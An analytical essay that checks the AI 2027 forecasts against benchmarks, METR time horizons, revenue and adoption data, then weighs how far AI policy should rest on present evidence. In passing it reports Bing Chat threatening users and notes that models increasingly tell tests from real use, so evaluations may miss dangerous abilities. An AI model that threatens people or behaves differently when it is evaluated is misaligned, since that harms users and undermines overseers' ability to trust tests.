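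In August the authors said their biggest error was in predicting public attention to AI. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase, although they thought people were plainly paying more attention than a year earlier. They may well be right, but critics of Kurzweil's marking objected to replacing a measure after it gives an unwelcome result.

### Other people's grades

Kokotajlo and Lifland have a stake in the result, but they published their spreadsheet so that others could redo the calculation. One outsider, an AI consultant in Hamburg, has followed 53 predictions from the scenario for about a year, using AI agents to gather evidence and approving each change of status by hand. By April 2026, according to *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026), 14 were confirmed, 3 ahead of schedule, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 "emerging" and 9 not yet testable.

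The tracker's headline figure is that 27 of the 53 predictions (51%) were confirmed, ahead or on track. Excluding the 22 without a clear verdict raises the share to 27 of 31, or 87%. This second figure overstates the scenario's accuracy if some predictions marked "emerging" are actually late. That seems possible, because the consultant also wrote that most of the predictions about capabilities were running behind.

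According to the same tracker, several risks arrived early. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's second agent becomes dangerously good at hacking in early 2027. About a year before then, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws without human help. If this pattern continues, the overall pace of progress is a poor guide to when particular dangers will appear.

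An earlier check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, concluded that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. That would mean five months of predicted progress took six months, a pace of about 83%. But "essentially" is a loose standard here, because no model had scored 85% on SWE-bench even by December.

These early successes are weak evidence that the scenario's ending will come true. According to a comment from Astral Codex Ten, reproduced in a fan-made index under *AI 2027*, the first predictions mostly extended existing trends, while the later ones depend on AI speeding up its own development. Someone who rejects that theory could have made much the same forecasts for 2025, because the two views lead to different forecasts only once AI does enough research to change the trend.

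Sarma and colleagues recommend much more thorough outside checks of influential forecasting models. They want organisations with no stake in the results to attack a model's main assumptions, measure how much each one affects its output, and compare its predictions with events as they happen, which is the only one of these checks that the Hamburg tracker does.

### The 2021 essay

Kokotajlo had published an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It described the next five years of AI, year by year. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that "he got it all right", then listed exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024 as Kokotajlo had predicted, and AI learned to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022, not 2025. The wave of AI propaganda he expected didn't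 materialise, which he has since conceded.

Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge. But his list is still revealing, because in two of the three cases Kokotajlo had predicted the event but expected it later than it happened. In 2025, Kokotajlo more often expected events too early.

### Medians that moved both ways

Journalists reported in early 2026 that the AI 2027 forecasters had pushed back their predictions. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several articles had compared an old *mode*, the single most likely year, with a new median. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and the rest later. The mode is 2027,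 but the median falls in 2029. A journalist who quotes the mode one year and the median the next will report a two-year delay, even though the forecast hasn't changed.

However, the authors had become less optimistic about how fast AI would progress. The table gives their median dates for an *automated coder* and for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The April 2026 medians come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

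| Forecast made | AGI: Kokotajlo | AGI: Lifland | Coder: Kokotajlo | Coder: Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | | |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 | | |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | | |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | | 2030 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

(Lifland's 2030 was for a slightly stronger milestone, the "superhuman coder".)

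Between December 2022 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's date for AGI moved later by about three and a half years, or 1.1 years per calendar year. But in 2018 his median had been about 2070, so over the longer period it moved forty years earlier. Lifland's date moved three and a half years later in the nine months after *AI 2027* appeared, then moved about a year and a half earlier in three months. In August 2026 both men moved their dates slightly earlier again, and their November forecast was earlier still.

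Two forecasters who move their dates in both directions and give their reasons are easier to trust than one who only ever moves the date later. But their revisions still come in runs. Kokotajlo moved his date earlier four times, then later four times, then earlier again. This is weak evidence that he reacts too slowly, though any forecaster would move the date somewhat later after a year without AGI, which explains some of his later dates.

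Since August their forecasts have also been harder to prove wrong, because they now predict what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it down. Lifland and colleagues reasonably say this is more informative than guessing at policy. But if governments or companies do slow development, nobody will be able to say for certain whether a missed date was an error.

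### The yardstick: METR's time horizon

The measure that moved these dates most in early 2026 was METR's *time horizon*. METR collects software tasks, from ones that take a minute to ones that take many hours, and times skilled people doing them. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate. If *t* is the time a person needs, the model's chance of success is roughly

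1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% horizon. METR also reports the 80% horizon, which is *h* divided by 4^(1/β) and is always shorter. The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the AI works on it, which may be much less.

| Model | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes |
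| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (tested March 2026) | At least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The January data implied that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates of the recent doubling time are around four months. From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon grew at least 274-fold in three years, which is eight doublings, or one every four and a half months.

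METR considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its set contains too few tasks that long. Once a model succeeds at most of the available tasks, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% has to be extrapolated, and a handful of results can change the estimate substantially. Adding longer tasks would help, but it requires paying skilled people to spend weeks on each.

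Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was just over three hours, about a fifth of its 50% horizon of 16 hours. If the curve holds, its 90% horizon was only about 70 minutes, so an employer who needs work to be right nine times in ten would have found the model much less capable than the 16-hour figure suggests.

On this measure, *AI 2027* looked accurate in February. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that the 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical trajectory from their model. The pace was 0.66 times that of the graph they originally published, which contained an error. But the scenario was on pace in 2025 partly because the steepest part of its trajectory had not begun. The trajectory reaches about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026. To get there from 3.1 hours in March, the horizon would have to double about every seven weeks. If it doubled every four months,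 it would reach about 15 hours, or two working days.

Even if AI's time horizon could be measured perfectly, it would still be unclear what horizon an automated coder needs. In April Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In August the authors therefore began to rely more on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift at AI companies was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

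Small changes to these inputs move the date by years. Starting from the factor of four that Anthropic's staff reported, with a doubling time of three and a half months, the model gives mid-2027. Starting from Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04, which comes from METR's more recent study, it gives spring 2030.

Uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates for the automated coder, which the authors found somewhat reassuring. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they admit that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before settling on his inputs for it.

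A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog raised a deeper objection, that making programmers faster is not evidence that AI can work without them. The reply was that AI takes over more and more of the work until programmers have none left to do. That may be true of writing code, but a small part of the job, such as deciding what to build, could take much longer to automate than the trend suggests.

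### From near zero to near full marks

Other tests have quickly gone from nearly impossible to nearly solved. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Epoch AI had corrected the problems in between and reduced their number from 50 to 43, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't plausibly explain such a large gain.

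Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small games whose rules the player has to work out, rose even faster. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory. The 62.7% score is fairer for comparing models, but the 99.9% score is a better guide to what someone can get out of GPT-6 Astra today.

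Forecasters have had trouble keeping up with AI progress. In mid-January, *Hurtling through 2026* predicted METR's 50% time horizon for the whole year, and by early March the forecast already looked too cautious.

### What people do with it

AI use has grown too, but much less evenly. In August 2026, McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%. Among American firms overall, the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census figures cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

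The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose findings MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. One reason may be that coding is only part of the work. As a rough calculation, if writing code became 2.8 times as fast and everything else took as long as before, releases would rise by 30% if coding had been about 36% of the work. Even if coding took no time at all, releases would rise by only 56%. The exact numbers mean little because coding activity is not the same as speed. But an automated coder, the first major milestone in *AI 2027*, could arrive on time without automating most of the work of producing software.

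Each kind of figure supports a different claim. Benchmarks and time horizons are good evidence that AI can do a certain type of task, usually one with a clear right answer, but they don't support claims about jobs. Adoption rates are evidence of deployment, though a company counts as a user whether its staff rely on AI all day or try it once a week. Evidence of transformation would have to appear in releases, profits, wages and national output, where the changes so far are modest.

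Revenue is harder to interpret. Customers have to find AI useful enough to pay for, so revenue is less easy to inflate than a benchmark score. Reuters reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, already above the $55 billion that *AI 2027* predicted for the leading company. But commenters on the August update objected that much of the money comes from trial projects and from AI suppliers financing their own customers, and that revenue can rise without the technology improving.

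Anthropic's revenue is also small compared with the economy. Adding the roughly $70 billion that Axios's unnamed sources gave for OpenAI in September makes about $135 billion, less than 0.5 per cent of American output. But Anthropic's revenue had been rising about tenfold a year. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that this trend would take it to $100 billion by the end of 2026, which they found hard to imagine. Two more years of tenfold growth from July 2026 would take it to $6.5 trillion, around a fifth of the American economy. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year, but even fivefold growth would produce $1.6 trillion by July 2028. If growth has not slowed sharply by then, the effects will be visible in ordinary economic statistics.

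## Whether such claims should be judged by present evidence

The combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI is less than 0.5% of American output. People who judge AI by its present size will think it minor, while those who extend Anthropic's recent growth by two years will expect an upheaval. They have the same figures but disagree about how much a projection should count. Sceptics often argue that we should judge claims about AI, like claims about the end of ageing, by what exists now.

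Judging predictions about AI by present evidence can mean two things. The weaker version is to be no more confident in a prediction than demonstrated results justify. The stronger version is to ignore, when deciding what to do, any outcome that nobody has demonstrated. The difference matters when an outcome is unlikely but serious. Suppose the evidence supports only a 5% chance that AI will help someone start a deadly epidemic by 2030. A government following the weaker version can accept that estimate and prepare for an epidemic, while one following the stronger version has to wait until an epidemic happens, or at least until there is proof that AI could cause one.

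The weak form is hard to argue with, so the dispute is about the strong form. Musk would have made fewer promises about self-driving cars if he had followed the weak form.

### The case for relying on ordinary evidence

The fullest case comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by two Princeton researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change the world as electricity and the internet did, over decades and through people's choices about how to use it. They reject both utopian and dystopian visions for treating AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

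Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventions, products and their slow spread, much like the stages of capability, deployment and transformation. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan lists language models as an invention and an AI code editor as a product, and warns that testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. In May 2025 he and Kapoor added that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts. If they are right, people will see the effects coming and have time to respond.

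Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distrust the probabilities that people assign to AI catastrophes. "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions," they wrote in their book *AI Snake Oil*. But they don't demand that policy rest only on present evidence. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* recommends reducing uncertainty and building resilience, the ability to absorb a catastrophe if one comes. Both mean spending money on things that haven't happened. The law-review site Jotwell points out that their argument also leaves room for laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

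Some politicians and investors come closer to the strong form. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects their statements. Governor Gavin Newsom called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed a California bill about the dangers of advanced AI. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants no new kind of regulation until we understand how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Seventeen academics led by Rishi Bommasani, however, would apply a high standard of evidence only to "highly committal" policies, which leaves governments free to take cheap or reversible steps sooner.

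Some opponents of building superintelligence apply the demand for present evidence to medicine. They say that supporters use promised cures to excuse the risks, and imply that anyone who wants to stop is in favour of death. They also doubt that AI's success with language is evidence that it will succeed with disease. Language models learned from billions of examples of text, and people could correct their answers within seconds. Nobody has comparable records of what happens inside human bodies, and testing a treatment for ageing takes years.

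Supporters reply that a superintelligence could run huge numbers of experiments on cells and short-lived animals. Perhaps it could, but more than 90% of the drugs that enter human trials fail after doing well in such experiments. The opponents' argument is better than simply asking for proof because it explains why results in one field may not carry over to another. Opponents add that the money could go directly to research on ageing. That is a fair challenge, since the only medical benefit of building superintelligence is the cures that people would otherwise get later or not at all.

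### The evidence dilemma

The main objection to waiting for evidence is that it may come too late. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The term goes back to the first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which warned that a sudden leap in capability could make some harms impossible to prevent.

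People often cite the dilemma as a reason to act early, but it is just as clearly a reason not to act too soon. Kapoor and Casper both helped write the 2026 edition, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. The edition doesn't necessarily represent each contributor's views, but the three probably disagree less than the titles of their own papers suggest.

The 2026 edition also shows how quickly evidence about AI goes out of date. It appeared in February and used research published before December 2025, when AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May, METR estimated that agents could complete tasks that take a person just over three hours, with an 80% success rate. The two figures may not use the same standard of reliability, but a reader who relied on the newest official review would have been far behind within three months.

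Present evidence can also misrepresent what AI systems can do now. Bengio and colleagues report that tests often overstate how useful a system is in practice, which supports the sceptics. They also report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so testing may miss a dangerous ability, and a clean result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) responds to this dilemma by treating some risks differently from others. It rejects "observe and mitigate" for severe harms, but it postpones work on some risks until there is more evidence about the capabilities behind them, because the company expects that researchers will still be able to foresee those risks. This makes sense only if safety research speeds up along with everything else, which the company can't guarantee.

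Sarma and colleagues think that waiting for experts to agree is "not a strategy", because experts will probably go on disagreeing until AGI arrives or plainly fails to. They compare AI with a war over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first settling how likely it is. They advise governments to begin with measures that would be useful whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050, such as hiring technical experts and learning to test AI systems. They also advise governments to be open about which other policies make sense only on one timetable, and to revisit those policies as evidence comes in.

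They also match the timing of each policy to the kind of evidence it needs. Retraining programmes can respond to job losses that have actually happened, though governments have to build the programmes beforehand. Security measures can't wait that long, because a model that could help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. This is the best answer to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from slow adoption. An economy may take decades to reorganise itself around AI, which gives workers some protection, but an attacker needs only one copy of one model. (Sarma and colleagues accept Narayanan and Kapoor's point that practical obstacles may still stop the attacker.)

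The weakness in this advice is the word "plausible". Planners are supposed to prepare for scenarios that are plausible, serious and neglected, but no government can prepare for every scenario that someone finds plausible. It has to decide which are likely enough to pay for.

### Who produces the evidence

Casper and colleagues also object that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a full account of what went wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and many of them have worked for the companies that regulation would affect. The article by Bommasani's seventeen academics did not disclose that five of them had ties to AI or technology businesses.

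A run of good results can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth. Even with a 1 in 10 chance of disaster on each flight, it would have had a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of surviving the first nine. Those flights were therefore weak evidence of safety, and engineers had given warnings before the tenth.

Casper and colleagues' comparison with tobacco is less convincing. They print recent statements about AI beside old ones from people who opposed action on smoking and climate change, and invite readers to guess which is which. The statements sound alike, but a request for evidence about a false alarm would sound the same, and all their examples are dangers that turned out to be real. One witness they quote told Congress in 1965 to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence", when there was already strong evidence that smoking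 caused lung cancer. He was ignoring the present evidence rather than relying on it too much.

### What failures and small results can show

Sceptics usually cite two kinds of present evidence: the long record of failed forecasts and how little AI or longevity medicine has achieved so far.

Failed forecasts are a reason to trust the forecaster less, but they don't show that the event won't happen. Suppose someone who gives AGI by 2035 a 10% chance hears a chief executive say that it is coming, and thinks he is three times as likely to say so if it is true as if it is false. She should move to 25%. If she later learns that he says it every year whether or not it is true, his statement gives her no evidence and she should return to 10%. She has no reason to go to zero, because her original estimate didn't depend on him.

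Small results are weak evidence against anything that grows exponentially. If a quantity doubles every *d* months, then *t* months before it reaches a threshold, it stands at this fraction of the threshold:

2^(−*t*/*d*)

A quantity that doubles every four months is at 1/8 of a threshold one year before crossing it, and at 1/64 two years before. An observer who saw it rise from 1/64 to 8/64 in a year, and expected the same increase every year, would predict that the remaining 56/64 would take eight more years, when it would take only one.

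Even the weak form of the demand allows this argument, because a measured growth rate is present evidence too. But the argument works only if the growth continues. Suppose the growth follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve that levels off at half the threshold. When the quantity reaches one eighth of the threshold, it is a quarter of the way to its ceiling, and its growth rate has fallen by a quarter. The doubling time would have stretched from four months to more than five, which good measurements could detect. A year earlier, growth would have slowed by only 4%, which nobody would have noticed.

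METR's time horizons have doubled about every four months. At that rate, AI would cross a threshold eight times as high as people thought only a year later, so the threshold's exact position matters fairly little. However, it must be on the same scale as the measurements. The doublings are good evidence about longer software tasks, but no number of them would show that AI can run a hospital.

Life expectancy has never shown a measured exponential trend of this kind. Death rates for Western Europeans aged 75 to 84 have been falling at about a sixth of the speed that escape velocity requires. If that speed were doubling every four months, it would reach the threshold in about a year, but it hasn't been doubling even every decade. If it stays the same, in 2100 it will still be a sixth of what is needed. People who expect AI to change this are predicting a new trend, and they have no measurements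 of it to extend. Modest results so far are therefore much better evidence against escape velocity by 2032 than against further rapid progress in AI.

### When a small chance is worth acting on

The strong form also fails as a rule for making decisions. Suppose a precaution costs $1 and would fully prevent a loss of $100. Without the precaution, the expected loss is $100 times the probability of the loss, so the precaution is worth taking whenever that probability is above 1%. Homeowners reason in roughly this way when they insure houses that have never burned down.

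The threshold rises if the precaution is unreliable. For a cost *C*, a loss *L* and a fraction *e* of the loss that the precaution prevents, it is worth taking when

*p* > *C* / (*eL*)

A precaution that prevents half of the loss is justified only if the probability of the loss is above 2%, and one that prevents a tenth of it only if the probability is above 10%. Advocates of precaution often leave out effectiveness (*e*), although nobody knows how well most proposed AI rules would work.

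The same reasoning can justify any policy if people can invent the probability. Suppose the loss is a trillion units, perhaps because someone has counted all future generations. A one-in-a-billion chance then gives an expected loss of 1,000 units, enough to justify a precaution a thousand times as expensive as the original one. At one in ten trillion, the expected loss is 0.1 units, and even the original precaution is a waste of money. No evidence could tell us which of these probabilities is right, so the policy depends on which one people choose.

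A made-up probability can also be used to argue against AI safety rules. About 60 million people die each year. If someone makes up a 1% chance that superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths, then every year of delay means almost 600,000 more expected deaths, and a safety rule that causes a delay seems indefensible.

Sarma and colleagues recognise this danger. They note that people can defend almost any safety spending by pointing to a catastrophe, while the harms of bad rules are hard to measure. For example, rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and nobody can list the inventions that rules prevented. They suggest choosing measures that are useful in many scenarios, but this helps only with measures that require little sacrifice. A government considering a ban on larger models still needs some idea of *p*.

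A government can at least check whether its decision depends on whose estimate it uses. Suppose two careful forecasters put the chance of a 100-unit loss at 0.5% and 3%, and each seems equally likely to be right. The expected loss from doing nothing is then 1.75 units, and a precaution against it costs 1. Suppose also that a study costing 0.1 would show which forecaster is right before the danger arrives. Half the time the government would pay 1 for the precaution, and half the time it would accept an expected loss of 0.5. Including the study, the average total is 0.85, compared with 1 for taking the precaution without the study and 1.75 for doing nothing.

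Casper and colleagues' main proposal follows the same logic. They distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from *process* rules, which govern how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a labelling requirement is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce evidence. They list fifteen such measures, including registers of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the United States and Britain each had only one of the fifteen fully in place in February 2025, a government institute that studies AI.

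They play down the burden a little. Registering a model is only paperwork, but an independent assessment takes money and access to secrets, and would be harder on a small company than on OpenAI. The reports are also useless unless a regulator has staff who can understand them. Still, people can support these measures without inventing a probability of catastrophe. It is enough that the probability is uncertain and better information could change a decision.

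### One standard for cures and catastrophes

Anyone who dismisses warnings of catastrophe because nobody has demonstrated one should not treat undemonstrated cures as a reason to hurry. Opponents of superintelligence who demand proof of the cures have to explain why they act on unproven dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor are consistent because they are sceptical of both the dangers and the cures. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but wanting the essay to be true is not evidence for it, just as wanting a cure for ageing to be close is not evidence that it is.

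Being consistent means using the same standard to judge how likely each claim is. How likely a claim must be before people act on it can still vary, because different mistakes harm different people.

| Mistake | Who mainly pays |
|---|---|
| Trusting a promised cure that never comes | Patients who took risks because of it, investors, and researchers whose funding went elsewhere |
| Dismissing a cure that would have come | People who die before it arrives |
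| Guarding against a harm that was never coming | Companies that obey the rules, and customers who get products later |
| Dismissing a harm that does come | Possibly everyone, including people who had no say |

If AI researchers really are taking up smoking because they expect a cure for cancer, they will suffer most of the harm if they are wrong. People who would die in an AI-enabled epidemic never agreed to the risk. Society can also recover more easily from a late cure than from a catastrophe. These are fair reasons to act on a smaller probability of harm than of benefit, but they are weaker than they first appear, because a late cure won't help a patient with a year to live, who had no say in the delay either.

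How much evidence to ask for also depends on who gains if the claim is wrong. A company that promises cures can raise money years before anyone knows whether the promise is true, so outsiders have good reason to ask it for more evidence than they would ask of a hospital. People who issue warnings can also benefit if the warnings bring them donations or lead to rules that keep out competitors.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

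Forecasts also affect the events they predict. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate. Companies began to use "Moore's Law" as a timetable because they expected to lose to their rivals if they fell behind it. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore's view that it became "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Predictions of AGI can work similarly, by attracting the money and people needed to build it.

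Investment is poor evidence that the predictions are right. Sarma and colleagues rate capital investment as a highly robust signal because it reflects industry's belief in near-term progress, and say their ratings account for how independent each signal is. But if investors put in money because they heard that AGI was five years away, treating their money as further support counts the same opinion twice. The computers bought with that money may still bring AGI closer, even if the original forecast had no basis.

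Warnings can prevent what they predict. Scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look. Countries then agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible, so the worst damage never happened. Judged by the outcome, the gloomiest predictions were wrong, although they helped prevent the damage. Under the strong form of the demand for present evidence, nobody would have had a reason to start looking.

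A forecaster can deal with this by making *conditional* forecasts. She might give AGI by 2032 a 50% chance if investment keeps growing, and a 25% chance if governments limit the largest training runs. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasts like these because a government can't learn from a single probability what its own decision would change. But we can score only the forecast whose condition comes true. She also has to state the conditions in advance, or she can blame any miss on a policy she thought of afterwards.

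### Naming results in advance

A middle position is to let projections guide cheap, reversible decisions now and to make expensive ones depend on intermediate results. Someone has to specify those results and their dates in advance, and outsiders have to judge whether they occurred.

Sarma and colleagues suggest forecasting tournaments about events 6 to 24 months away. One benefit is that forecasters get feedback, which they can't get from a question about 2050. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. Machine learning researchers were better calibrated in the second year than in the first, but superforecasters kept underestimating progress, so practice evidently helps some people more than others.

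Governments and companies can also use such results as triggers for action. Some companies' safety plans already require extra protections once a model shows a dangerous ability, so a company can continue as long as it has no evidence of danger. Other plans require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it, so they must stop if they lack that evidence. Twelve companies published or updated safety plans in 2025, but most of the plans were voluntary.

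Triggers need exact wording. In one example from Sarma and colleagues, people should rethink any plan that assumes AGI is far off once AI shows it can complete software projects of several weeks by itself. In 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 finished a programming task that would take a person 2 to 17 weeks, so this trigger has arguably been met. But that May, METR put the length of tasks that AI completes four times out of five at only about three hours. The trigger's wording leaves open how many projects AI must complete, how often it must succeed and who decides.

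A better version might require an AI system to complete at least 80% of fifty unpublished projects by the end of 2027, each of which would take a skilled person two weeks or more. An evaluator with no stake in an AI company would choose the projects and publish the result. Governments would also have to say beforehand what they would do if an AI system passed. Sarma and colleagues doubt that automatic responses are wise, because the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. But they also observe that AI has repeatedly passed remarkable milestones with little effect on policy. Agreeing to hold a public review within three months would at least make the result hard to ignore.

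This approach has limits. If AGI arrives within a year or two, it may come before the milestones, and some disasters have no milder version that happens first. The XPRIZE longevity competition already has tests, judges and a 2030 deadline, but a winning treatment could still have no effect on how long people live.

Forecasters should also say beforehand how much a result would change their minds. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2032 a 30% chance, and thinks AI has a 60% chance of passing the test of fifty projects if AGI is coming by then and a 20% chance if it isn't. Her estimate should rise to 56% if AI passes and fall to 18% if it fails. A forecaster who thinks AI is equally likely to pass whether or not AGI is coming by 2032 needs a different test, because neither result should change her estimate.
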